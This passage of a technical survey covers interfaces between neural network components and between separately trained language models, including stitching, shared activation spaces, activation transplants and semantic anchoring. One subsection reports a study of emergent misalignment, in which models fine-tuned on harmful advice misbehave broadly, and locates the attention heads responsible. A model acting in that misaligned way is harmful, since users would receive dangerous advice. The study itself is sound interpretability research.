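In *Weights to Code*, a successor to this work, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) relax the restriction on values by training a transformer whose variables are single numbers of any size. The choice of which variables to read still becomes discrete. They then search for a formula, such as 2u + v, that fits each small MLP. They report results comparable to those of an earlier method for recurrent networks, and their method can also handle tasks with continuous intermediate values. The connections between components are exact,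 but the formulas are fitted to examples, so a contract based on a formula still needs to be checked on other inputs.

### A vocabulary of vectors

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) give each attention head or MLP in an existing network a codebook, typically of 10,000 vectors. They replace the component's output with the sum of the few codebook vectors most similar to it, then fine-tune the whole network to work with this restriction. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 transmits 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

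In a test with a known answer, the network had to predict random walks through 100 numbered states. Many codes responded to a single state, and swapping them for another state's codes shifted the predictions almost entirely to those for the other state. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar next tokens. Training had thus merged states whose differences mattered little to the prediction, much as Li and colleagues do deliberately.

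In a language model with 410 million parameters, using 8 codes per attention head reduced next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes, accuracy was 48.4%. Generating text with a codebook model of this size took about twice as long, even with a fast method for finding the most similar codes.

This also gives a weaker contract than a Transformer Program does. A head can write only certain vectors, but these are added to everything else in the residual stream, so the next component's precondition has to cover every sum that can occur.

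### Fewer connections instead of fewer values

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the connections within a transformer. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 weights in the sparsest models. Circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

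One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to write a contract for each signal.

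The signals are still continuous, and this matters in a circuit that closes nested lists. The circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give 0.01, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. A long nested list can therefore produce a weaker nesting signal than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model, and long lists caused the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit's contract was missing a precondition on the length of the list. When Gao and colleagues forced every signal in a circuit to take one of two values, the circuits still worked on only some tasks.

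Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues do not expect this kind of model to match the most capable models, and had not scaled it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained small maps that translate between a sparse model and an ordinary one. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type of mark.

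A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests individual weights in one of these models, in another sparse model trained on simple stories, and in ordinary models for comparison. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models.

### Where an exact interface is affordable

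Some of the lost performance may be recoverable. Friedman and colleagues' programs failed on a task that the programs' design could solve, so better training methods would help. Gao and colleagues found that making sparse models larger, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, made them more capable and easier to interpret. The extra computation is harder to eliminate. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make sparse weights as efficient as dense ones.

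Not every interface may need to be exact. In Li and colleagues' experiments with order selection, the first one to three conversions did not reduce accuracy, and the losses came from converting the blocks below. This makes sense because an interface near the output has to carry little more than a choice between four emotions, while an earlier one has to carry whatever the later blocks may need. A network could therefore keep ordinary layers at the bottom and pass symbols to a logic circuit at the top. The evidence comes from one run per model on one easy kind of task, and Li and colleagues did not try connecting a different producer to such an interface.

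## Shared interfaces within and between pretrained language models

Li and colleagues had to retrain their networks to get an exact interface. An ordinary pretrained language model may already have a looser one, where it stores information in a form that several later computations use. Separately trained models might store similar information in forms that a simple map can convert from one model to another. Nobody designed these interfaces, so researchers have to find them. Most of the evidence comes from preprints published in 2026.

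### Comparing activations by what comes next

Suppose a language model separately reads two short programs, one that leaves x = 3 and y = 1 and another that leaves x = 3 and y = 7. If it is then asked for x, it should answer 3 in both cases. If it is instead told to copy y into x and print x, it should answer 1 after the first program and 7 after the second. A test based only on the first question would treat the model's activations after the two programs as the same.

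Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, therefore compare activations by the model's responses to many possible operations. They store the activation h at the end of a text and only then choose an operation k, such as copying, comparing or inverting. The response to k is a probability distribution over the next output y:

σ_k(h) = p(y | text so far, k).

An activation's future signature consists of its responses to all the operations, and two activations count as equivalent if their signatures are close. This definition resembles Bagheri's semantic state. It has the same limit as Li and colleagues' interfaces, because a new operation may depend on a difference between activations that none of the old operations used.

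### Four candidate interfaces

Ma and colleagues then trained small encoders to compress h into a code, and small decoders to reconstruct h from the code. They compared four designs:

- **Shared:** one code serves every operation.
- **Local:** each operation has its own code.
- **Mixture:** a gate combines shared and local codes, depending on the operation.
- **Distributed:** the information stays spread over several components.

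The designs are compared by description length. This measure treats the model's responses as a message sent in batches to a receiver, who predicts each batch using an interface trained on the earlier ones. A response that the receiver gave a probability of 0.5 adds −log 0.5 = 0.69 nats to the total (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while one given a probability of 0.8 adds only 0.22. The total also includes a term for the complexity of the interface. A design achieves a shorter description length if training on one operation helps it predict the next.

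The winner must also keep distortion low. Distortion is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's responses to the original activation and to the reconstruction. It is zero if the responses are identical.

| Interface | Length, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Distortion, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Length, Llama-3-8B | Distortion, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
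| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

Shared outperformed the runner-up, Local, by 0.216 nats on Qwen (95% interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 nats on Llama (0.208 to 0.391). Both had the same number of parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The three task families involved small programs, simple proofs and relations between entities. When Ma and colleagues trained the interfaces on two families and tested them on the third, average distortion was 0.387 for Shared and 0.429 for Local.

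Shared is shorter but hardly more accurate, and none of the designs is very accurate. The divergence between a certain "yes" and a coin toss is 0.22 nats, or 0.31 bits. By the paper's formula, every design's average distortion is higher than this, whichever unit the paper uses. The codes therefore lose much of what determines the model's later responses. The size of Shared's advantage also depends on the penalty for complexity.

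### Does the model use the shared code?

A short code may describe the model well even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the model keeps two copies of x, one for questions about x and one for comparisons. This arrangement is local, but one shared code is still the shortest description, because an encoder can read either copy and a decoder can write both. Transplanting the code would change both copies, so a successful transplant would not show that the model itself uses a shared code.

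Ma and colleagues inserted the code from one text into the model's run on another. The intended change occurred in 91% of cases with the shared code, compared with 72% for local, 65% for mixture and 48% for distributed codes. They also report a combined score, which averages this success rate with the share of unrelated information left intact and the share of cases without unnecessary copying from the other text. The shared code scored 0.87. The success rate is more informative than the combined score, because an intervention that did nothing would score 0, 1 and 1 on the three parts, for an average of 0.67, which is higher than the scores for mixture (0.64) and distributed (0.46) codes.

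Blocking the routes between components is a better way to find out what the model uses. If a transplant has an effect Δ_total, and an effect Δ_blocked remains when a path is blocked, the mediated fraction is

(Δ_total − Δ_blocked) / Δ_total.

It averaged 0.749 for 25 paths aligned with the shared interface and 0.150 for 25 comparison paths of similar length and strength. Some gap is expected because the method keeps a path only if blocking it reduces the effect and restoring the code brings the effect back.

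As a more independent check, Ma and colleagues tested their method blind on small transformers with known designs. They built four networks of each type, and the method classified 14 of the 16 correctly. Of the 12 networks without a shared interface, it misclassified one as shared, an error rate of 8.3%, which is above the 5% limit they had set. With only 12 networks, a single error exceeds that limit, and the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 38%.

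The method made both of its errors on local networks, classifying one of the four as shared and another as mixture. Local also ranked second in both language models, so the test is weakest on the distinction that matters most there, between shared and local. The results favour a shared interface over the other three designs for these operations, but they don't rule out duplicate copies. The recovered coordinates also aren't unique, since another set of directions, which the paper calls J-space, performed about equally well in transplants.

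### Available everywhere or used everywhere

The idea of a shared internal state appeared earlier in theories of consciousness. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory holds that specialised processes in the human mind communicate by broadcasting through a common store of limited capacity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. According to Ma and colleagues, it reports representations that are available throughout a model and that the model can put into words.

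Ma and colleagues argue that such availability does not establish a shared interface. A model could make a fact available everywhere and still pass it to each later computation by a separate route. For a contract, this difference determines what a developer can replace. A new producer has to write one valid packet if the interface is shared, but it has to supply each consumer separately if the routes are separate. In the latter case, an experiment that reads the fact from only one place will miss the other routes.

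*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a causal test for models trained with an explicit workspace, in which modules write packets to a broadcast that other modules receive. The simplest intervention sets every received broadcast to zero to test whether the model depends on it. Another transplants a broadcast from a different run. This can affect a module through the broadcast's content or by changing the module's queries, which determine what it retrieves. To separate these effects, the protocol also combines the transplanted broadcast with the original queries, and the original broadcast with the queries that the transplant produced.

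### From stitching to layer maps

Research on interfaces between models began with image networks. Model stitching runs an input through the lower layers of network A, translates the resulting activation with a learned map T, and passes it to the upper layers of network B:

output = B_upper(T(A_lower(x))).

Model stitching connects the lower layers of one trained network, A, to the upper layers of another, B, through a small trained layer. If the combined network works, B's upper layers can use A's information once the added layer has translated it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) did early work on this method in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) returned to it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*.

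However, a stitched model's success may come partly from the map T itself, because a powerful enough T can learn part of the task if training rewards correct answers. Sutter and colleagues raise a similar problem for alignment maps, and restricting the map to a simple form helps in both cases. Stitching also needs a new map for every ordered pair of models, so connecting ten models in both directions takes 90 maps.

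It is also unclear which layers to connect. A common choice is to pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 10 of 20 with layer 15 of 30. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learn a table of weights α for each input. Multiplying α by X, the stacked activations from all of A's layers, gives a weighted mixture of those activations for each layer of B. A single small network then translates all the mixtures into B's coordinates.

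Sudakov and colleagues learned maps from the layers of one language model to those of another, across 42 pairs of seven models. Each layer of the target model drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the source model, and limiting it to a single source layer lowered every retrieval score. On one of these scores, the learned maps reached 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for the best fixed pairing of layers. A contract for "the activation after layer 15" may therefore have no exact counterpart at any one layer of another model. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred a hallucination detector and a steering vector, which is a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour.

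### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid the growing number of pairwise maps by translating every model's activations into one common space, called the Universal Activation Bus. Each model m has an encoder E_m into this space and a decoder D_m back out of it. Training aims for two properties on any text x:

D_m(E_m(h_m(x))) ≈ h_m(x)

E_m(h_m(x)) ≈ E_n(h_n(x)).

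The first line means that a model can recover its own activation from the common space. The second means that two models encode the same text in the same way. Together they allow translation from model m to model n through D_n(E_m(h_m(x))). Ten models need ten encoder–decoder pairs instead of 90 direct maps between models.

The one-bit example shows why training uses the same text for every model. Producers A and C emit the same two vectors with opposite meanings, so we can tell that C's encoder must change the sign only by comparing their outputs on the same bit.

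The encoder and decoder have several steps:

N_m(h) = W_m((h − μ_m)/σ_m)

E_m(h) = Φ_in(A_m N_m(h))

D_m(z) = N_m⁻¹(B_m Φ_out(z)).

Here N_m standardises each coordinate and then whitens the activation. Each model has its own adapter matrices, A_m and B_m, and all models share the small networks Φ_in and Φ_out. Whitening does not determine the rotation, so the adapters have to learn it from the paired texts. Models split text into tokens differently, so Kim and colleagues used only texts that end at a token boundary in every source model.

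The training loss has a term for each model's reconstruction of its own activation, one for translation between models, and a contrastive term. The contrastive term trains the encoders to place two models' encodings of the same text closer together than encodings of different texts. Kim and colleagues trained the bus on four source models from the Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 families, each with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They took all activations from halfway through each model's layers.

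### Adding another model

To add a model u, Kim and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained. For each text x, they average the source models' encodings to get a target c(x). They then train only u's adapters to reduce two errors, the reconstruction error for u's own activation and the distance

‖E_u(h_u(x)) − c(x)‖².

Existing models and tools must stay unchanged when a new model joins, a requirement software engineers call backward compatibility. In the main experiment, the new model was OLMo-2-7B. Its adapters needed about 10,000 text positions, and using ten times as many brought no material improvement.

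To test the common space, Kim and colleagues encoded a text with one model and searched for the same text among 3,600 encodings from another. On text like the training data, the search succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. On texts from nine unrelated collections, such as maths problems, toxic comments and film reviews, it succeeded 61 to 79% of the time. Many of these texts resembled each other, and the correct text was among the ten closest matches 80 to 91% of the time.

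Retrieval scores can be high even when the encoding loses much of the variation in the activations. The common space has 3,072 dimensions and OLMo's activations have 4,096. Since whitening spreads the variation roughly equally over all directions, a linear code of this size could keep about 75% of it. OLMo's reconstruction kept 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the same calculation gives 60%, and the reconstruction kept 59%. Its retrieval was still at least 99.9% on familiar text.

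The word "universal" also needs qualifying, because Kim and colleagues screened the models before training the bus. They tested whether a linear map could match each candidate model's activations to Llama's on 4,096 texts not used to fit the map, and kept only the models for which the map matched the right text more than half the time.

| Candidate | Right text found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | keep |
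| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | keep |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | keep |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | keep |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | reject |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | reject |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | reject |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | reject |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | reject |

The screening rejected five of nine candidates, and using Qwen as the reference gave the same split. Ten more models later joined the bus, but they all came from the source models' families, so OLMo is the only model from a new family to join. The screening tried only a linear map at one depth. A more flexible map or another layer might have worked, so a rejection does not prove that a model represents different information.

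### Tools that read the common space

Kim and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read an activation, to detect nine properties of a text. They trained the probes on encodings from the four source models and then applied them unchanged to OLMo. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. It averaged 0.966 on the source models and 0.959 on OLMo. Separate probes trained on each source model's original activations averaged 0.963.

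The tests for maths, science, factual questions and toxicity were easy. Their positive and negative texts came from different datasets, so a probe could score well by recognising a dataset's style, and all scores were at least 0.98. For emotion, where both kinds of text came from the same dataset, the source models scored 0.81 to 0.89 and OLMo scored 0.86. OLMo did clearly worse than the source models on bias, scoring 0.85 compared with at least 0.96.

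The common space also gives each feature the same index in every model. A single sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on the source models' encodings, activated 32 latents for each text. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents matched, and the overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo. This avoids the mismatched indices that Paulo and Belrose found between separately trained autoencoders. However, replacing a model's activation with this autoencoder's reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss two to six times as much as using a reconstruction from an autoencoder trained for that model alone.

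Kim and colleagues also used a tool that describes activations of Qwen2.5-7B in words, and applied it to other models by translating their activations into Qwen's coordinates. A text classifier, trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations, then used the descriptions to identify which of the nine collections each text came from. It was right 95% of the time for Qwen and 85 to 94% for the other models. For OLMo, it correctly classified only 6% of the texts from the sentiment collection, although the probe for sentiment scored 0.97 on OLMo's encodings. The common space therefore contained the sentiment information, but it was lost during translation into Qwen's coordinates and then into words.

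### Running one model on another's activation

Kim and colleagues also passed translated activations to another model's upper layers. They gave models A and B the same text and replaced B's activation at the final token, halfway up the model, with the translation of A's. B's upper layers then predicted the next token.

| Activation from | Upper layers | Original models agree | Combined model agrees with the receiver | Extra loss (nats) |
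|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen3 | 67.2% | 86.6% | 0.047 |
| Qwen3 | Llama | 67.2% | 78.6% | 0.010 |
| Llama | Falcon3 | 60.5% | 87.7% | −0.008 |
| Falcon3 | OLMo | 58.7% | 72.4% | 0.381 |
| OLMo | OLMo | 100% | 92.4% | 0.045 |

Across all pairs of different models, the combined model agreed with the original receiver on 72 to 88% of predictions. The receiver also determined how the combined model identified itself. When asked which AI model it was, the combined model with Qwen's upper layers output "Qwen" even though the activation came from Llama.

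These results show that the upper layers can use a translated activation, at least at one position, but not that A passed any new information to B. B had already processed the same text and still had its own activations at every earlier position. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim to have stitched whole models together.

They call the bus an "activation contract", and it fixes the coordinates for everything that joins it. But its conditions are average errors on sampled texts, not a validity set. A 14% disagreement between the combined model and the receiver could be harmless variation in wording or a failure on one kind of question, and the contract doesn't specify which is acceptable.

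### A close match that failed

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports a very different result. Zhang and Xin trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, which has the same tokenizer. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, after scaling both to the same length. Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered questions that required several steps of reasoning.

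| What the receiver gets | Outputs containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| A small addition from the sender | 9.3% |
| A blend with weight 0.3 on the sender | 4.9% |
| The sender's activations, rescaled | 0.8% |
| The sender's activations | 0.3% |
| Translated activations from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

Replacing the receiver's activations with the sender's reduced the number of correct outputs from 35 to 1 out of 396. The small gain from adding a little of the sender's activation is within the margin of error. When Zhang and Xin fed the receiver's own activations back through the same software, performance did not change, so the insertion itself did not cause the drop.

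The failure was partly due to vector length. The map had learned to match activations scaled to length 1, so its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the receiver's own activations averaged 68.7. A later layer's ordinary output would overwhelm a vector 80 times too short. Rescaling corrected the length, but only three of 396 answers were then correct.

The receiver was already weak, and ordinary text from the smaller model didn't help it either (8.3%), so the task left little chance of finding a benefit from communication. The drop from 35 correct outputs to one is still strong evidence that the translated activations were unusable in this setting.

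### Why a close match can be useless

Even a cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, which gives a vector of length 68.7 a perpendicular error of about 16. Whether this error matters depends on what the next layer reads.

Suppose activations are (10, 1) for a 1 and (10, −1) for a 0, and the consumer reads the sign of the second coordinate. Replacing (10, 1) with (10, −1) gives a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the consumer reads the wrong bit. Replacing it with (1, 1) lowers the similarity to 0.77, but the consumer reads the right bit. The first coordinate dominates the similarity because it is large, but it carries no information because it is the same for every input. Zhang and Xin's map explained 88% of the variation between activations, so it learned more than the component common to all of them. The receiver may have depended on information in the remaining 12%.

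Similarly, an encoding can pass a retrieval test but lose a detail that a later layer needs. The test only requires the right text to be closer than the alternatives, and preserving the topic can be enough for that. Adding more candidate texts makes the test harder, but it still doesn't measure whether a particular consumer works with the encoding. The error may also be what Grant and colleagues call pernicious, meaning that it activates pathways the receiver does not normally use.

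Several differences could explain why Kim and colleagues' experiment was more successful than Zhang and Xin's. Kim and colleagues selected compatible models, used decoders that restored the receiver's usual scale, and replaced only one position. Zhang and Xin translated the whole sequence of activations, which left the receiver with no intact positions at that layer. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

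### Sending something the receiver has not read

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran a harder test of whether an activation can carry information that the receiving model lacks. The receiving model was given only the prompt "Answer:", and its activation at the last position was replaced with the translation of another model's activation for a question. If the transfer worked, the generated text should resemble that question more than 19 other questions.

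The translation looked promising before generation. For three pairs of models, a small trained network identified the receiver's activation for the right question 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A fourth pair, with FLAN-T5's encoder as the target, stayed at chance. Results during generation were much less consistent.

| Sender and receiver | Retrieval before insertion | Text matches the question | Text matches after inserting another question |
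|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the pair with Phi-3-mini as the receiver showed an effect, and the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The statistical test treats each pair's 30 trials as independent, but they were ten questions repeated three times each, so the seven successes could have come from as few as three questions. AI agents ran the experiments and the statistical analysis under the direction of the paper's single author.

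Even successful transfers did not preserve the exact question. For "What is the square of 9?", the receiver wrote about the area of a triangle. For a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as transferring a vehicle, an activation that has an effect, without transferring its content. A meaning contract would require the content as well, because a consumer cannot return 81 if it receives only the general topic of arithmetic.

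### Attention heads with a common ancestor

Components are easier to exchange between models that started as the same model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics.

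For each version, Haseeb and Tahir found the direction that separated activations for harmful and harmless responses, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model in that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas random rankings would have about 0.001 in common on average. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned responses from 39% to 23% for the medical version, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports.

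They then transplanted the outputs of the three common heads between versions, without an adapter. To measure the effect, they used fixed pairs of responses and calculated how much more probable the model considered the harmful one. If S is this preference, the share of the heads' effect that a transplant recovers is

(S_transplant − S_original heads) / (S_target − S_original heads).

The finance version's average preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with the original model's heads and rose to −0.037 with the medical version's heads, so the transplant recovered (−0.037 + 0.107) / (0.013 + 0.107), or about 58% of the effect. Averaging the ratio over individual prompts instead gives 59%, the lowest of the six transfers between versions. The highest was 119%, from sports to medical.

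The shared starting point probably explains why no adapter was necessary. All three versions were fine-tuned from the same weights, so their heads kept the same numbering and largely the same coordinates. Separately trained models have neither advantage. The averages are imprecise because there were only nine pairs of responses, and the recovered share on single prompts ranged from 2% to 273%. All nine pairs came from the medical version, and Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether the transplants change what a model writes when it generates its own response.

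## Networks trained to a published interface

When models are trained separately, someone normally has to find a translation between their activations afterwards. The alternative is to fix the interface first and train every component to fit it. Researchers had tried several versions of this approach before Bagheri proposed writing the interface down as a contract.

### Feature extractors that share a head

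Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, split image classifiers into a feature extractor, which turns the image into features, and a task head, which turns the features into a class. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, then attached each network's head to the other's extractor.

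To make the components compatible, Gygli and colleagues gave both networks an auxiliary head with shared weights. In one version, this head predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In another, it distinguishes the nine common classes. Both extractors then have to produce features that the same head can use. Gygli and colleagues also tried starting both networks from identical random weights.

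| Training | Accuracy after swapping heads |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Same starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared head for the common classes | 65.8% |
| All three methods | 76.7% |
| Original networks, heads not swapped | 85.6% |

Using the three methods together did not reduce accuracy on the original tasks. Both networks were trained at the same time in this experiment. In another, one network was trained first, its auxiliary heads were frozen, and the other network was then trained to fit them. Accuracy after swapping was 72.7% in that case, so a new component can be trained to work with an existing one. The contract is then a file of frozen weights. A developer can train against this file, but it is hard to say what the file requires, since a head that detects rotation doesn't specify how the features should represent a cat.

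The extractors did not need to produce the same features. The two networks' features correlated more strongly with each other when the rotation head was used (0.38) than when the head for common classes was used (0.19), but swapping gave better results with the common-classes head. This fits the idea of a validity set, in which many different packets can carry the same meaning.

A shared head can also make it easier to update many devices. Gygli and colleagues trained three extractors of different designs with one head on five classes, then used one of the extractors to retrain only the head to recognise ten. The new head was 91.7% and 91.6% accurate when attached unchanged to the other two extractors, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained separately on all ten classes.

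Adding compatibility late worked less well. When the two networks started from different pretrained weights, accuracy with the rotation head fell from 50.1% to 19.7%, and with the common-class head from 65.8% to 52.3%. Gygli and colleagues conclude that training should encourage compatibility from the beginning.

The networks rescale their features using averages. Averages from training were unreliable after a swap, so Gygli and colleagues calculated them from each batch of test images instead. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, and a contract would have to cover whole batches.

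### A vocabulary as the interface

*LegoNN* (Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues, 2022) uses an interface that people can read. It covers translation and speech recognition models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output text. The encoder normally passes the decoder vectors with no fixed meaning. In LegoNN, it instead passes a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of word pieces or speech sounds, at each position in the sequence.

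An extra training loss teaches the encoder to assign high probability to the correct output text. A translation encoder therefore produces a rough translation by itself, which the decoder improves. To test the interface, Dalmia and colleagues swapped encoders between separately trained English–German systems and measured quality in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The swap lowered the score from 29.2 to 28.7 with the extra loss, and from 29.2 to 0.0 without it.

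Even without the extra loss, the encoder outputs a list of the right length whose entries are positive and add up to 1, so it passes both a shape check and a region check. The swap fails because the entries no longer stand for the words in the vocabulary, which is the same kind of failure as Producer C's reversed signs.

The decoders also worked on new tasks without further training. A decoder from a German–English system, combined with a Romanian encoder, scored 35.0 BLEU, compared with 34.0 for a system trained only on Romanian–English. The Romanian data contained 610,000 sentence pairs and the German data 7.4 million, so the German–English decoder had been trained on far more English. A German–English decoder combined with a speech encoder got 18.4% of words wrong on recordings from the European Parliament, the same as a purpose-built system. A version of the decoder that received only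 a ranking of the most likely entries, without their probabilities, did worse on both tasks (33.0 BLEU and 22.8% of words wrong).

Readable packets also help locate faults, because a developer can score the encoder's text before the decoder changes it. A system that used these packets scored 0.8 BLEU lower than an ordinary system on English–German translation.

However, whoever writes such a contract has to anticipate its uses. Dalmia and colleagues built the vocabulary for the Romanian experiment from the text of both datasets, and they recommend combining the units that several future tasks may need. They also point out that a vocabulary of written word pieces discards the speaker's tone and emotion. No later decoder could recover these from the packet.

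### A fixed direction for every class

Image search has a simpler consumer. A search service stores the features of all its images, called the gallery, and compares them with the features of each query. If a new model changes the features, the service normally has to process the whole gallery again. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, study when it can avoid this. Let d be a distance, x a gallery image and y a query. The new model is compatible with the old one if

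d(old(x), new(y)) ≤ d(old(x), old(y)) when x and y belong to the same class, and

d(old(x), new(y)) ≥ d(old(x), old(y)) when they belong to different classes.

One method fixes the final classifier before training. It assigns each class one of D + 1 equally spaced directions, where D is the number of features. Two features, for example, give three directions 120 degrees apart. Every model learns to place photographs of cats near the same published direction, and unused directions remain free for future classes.

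Biondi and colleagues prove that models trained this way satisfy both conditions on average if each update makes the features of each class cluster more tightly. For a simplified version of the argument, suppose all features have length 1 and the old features of a class are spread evenly around its direction w. Their average is then a·w, where a is at most 1 and is larger for tighter clusters. Let the new average be b·w. The expected cosine similarity of two independently chosen features is the dot product of their class averages, and the cosine between the directions of any two different classes is −1/D.

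| Query and gallery image | Both from the old model | Query from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | a² | ab |
| Different classes | −a²/D | −ab/D |

If b is larger than a, the new queries are closer to their own class and further from the others. With D = 2, a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the similarity rises from 0.64 to 0.72 within a class and falls from −0.32 to −0.36 between classes. If an update makes the clusters looser, both conditions fail on average. The theorem therefore assumes that the update is an improvement and proves that old and new features can then be mixed.

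The definition requires the conditions to hold for every pair of images, but the theorem shows only that they hold on average. Biondi and colleagues acknowledge that individual pairs can violate the conditions. Their earlier paper, *Stationary Representations* (2024), established only the condition for images of the same class. It used ordinary distance, while the later proof uses the angle between features.

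### Exporter, importer and anchor

In image search, the consumer is a formula that nobody has to train. Bagheri wanted the consumer to be another neural network that continues the computation. In his experiments, a model passes its own intermediate state through the interface in these steps:

private state → exporter → packet → importer → private state

The exporter is the published function that turns the state into a packet, and it depends only on the state's shape. The importer is a layer that each model learns during its own training to turn packets into a form the rest of the model can use. In an exchange, the recipient's importer receives the donor's packet instead of the recipient's own.

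The exporter alone doesn't determine what a packet means, because a model can learn any private state and therefore emit any code. Bagheri adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_anchor.

The loss term L_task rewards correct answers. The loss term L_anchor penalises the model when a published readout, applied to the packet, gives a result that differs from the semantic state. Bagheri calls this semantic anchoring. Developers may share training data and the published readout, but they may not use each other's weights, activations or packets.

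The main test is a transplant. Bagheri replaces the recipient's packet with the donor's and measures how probable the recipient considers the right answer. If p is this probability, the recovery is

(p_transplant − p_corrupt) / (p_clean − p_corrupt),

where p_clean and p_corrupt come from the recipient's own runs on the original example and on an altered version. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, and the transplant gives 0.7, the recovery is 0.75. As a control, the donor also sends a packet from the altered example. This should not help, because it carries the wrong information.

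### Equally accurate models with different codes

Among the eight equally accurate key-value models from the introduction, packets exchanged between two models worked reliably only when both had been anchored. Each input contains two key-value pairs and a query for one of the keys, with eight possible keys and four possible values. The models trained on 360 such combinations, and Bagheri tested the exchange on 108 others.

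| Donor | Recipient | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored | Anchored | 100% |
| Not anchored | Not anchored | 35.65% |
| Not anchored | Anchored | 21.06% |
| Anchored | Not anchored | 15.39% |

The published readout got the right value from 0% of the packets in two of the unanchored models and from 28.7% in the other two. This may be because each unanchored model uses one coordinate per value but in its own order. The readout would then be right only for values in their published place, which would be none of the four values in two models and one of the four in each of the others.

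The last row of the table is the most useful for someone writing a contract. Producers that follow the published code do not help a consumer that has learned a private one, and perfect accuracy on the task does not show which code a consumer has learned.

Another experiment, again with packets of four numbers, separated the effect of anchoring from that of the packet's size and coordinates. The table gives the average recovery.

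| Training | Donor's packet | Altered packet |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 0.976 | 0.007 |
| Same exporter, not anchored | 0.246 | 0.251 |
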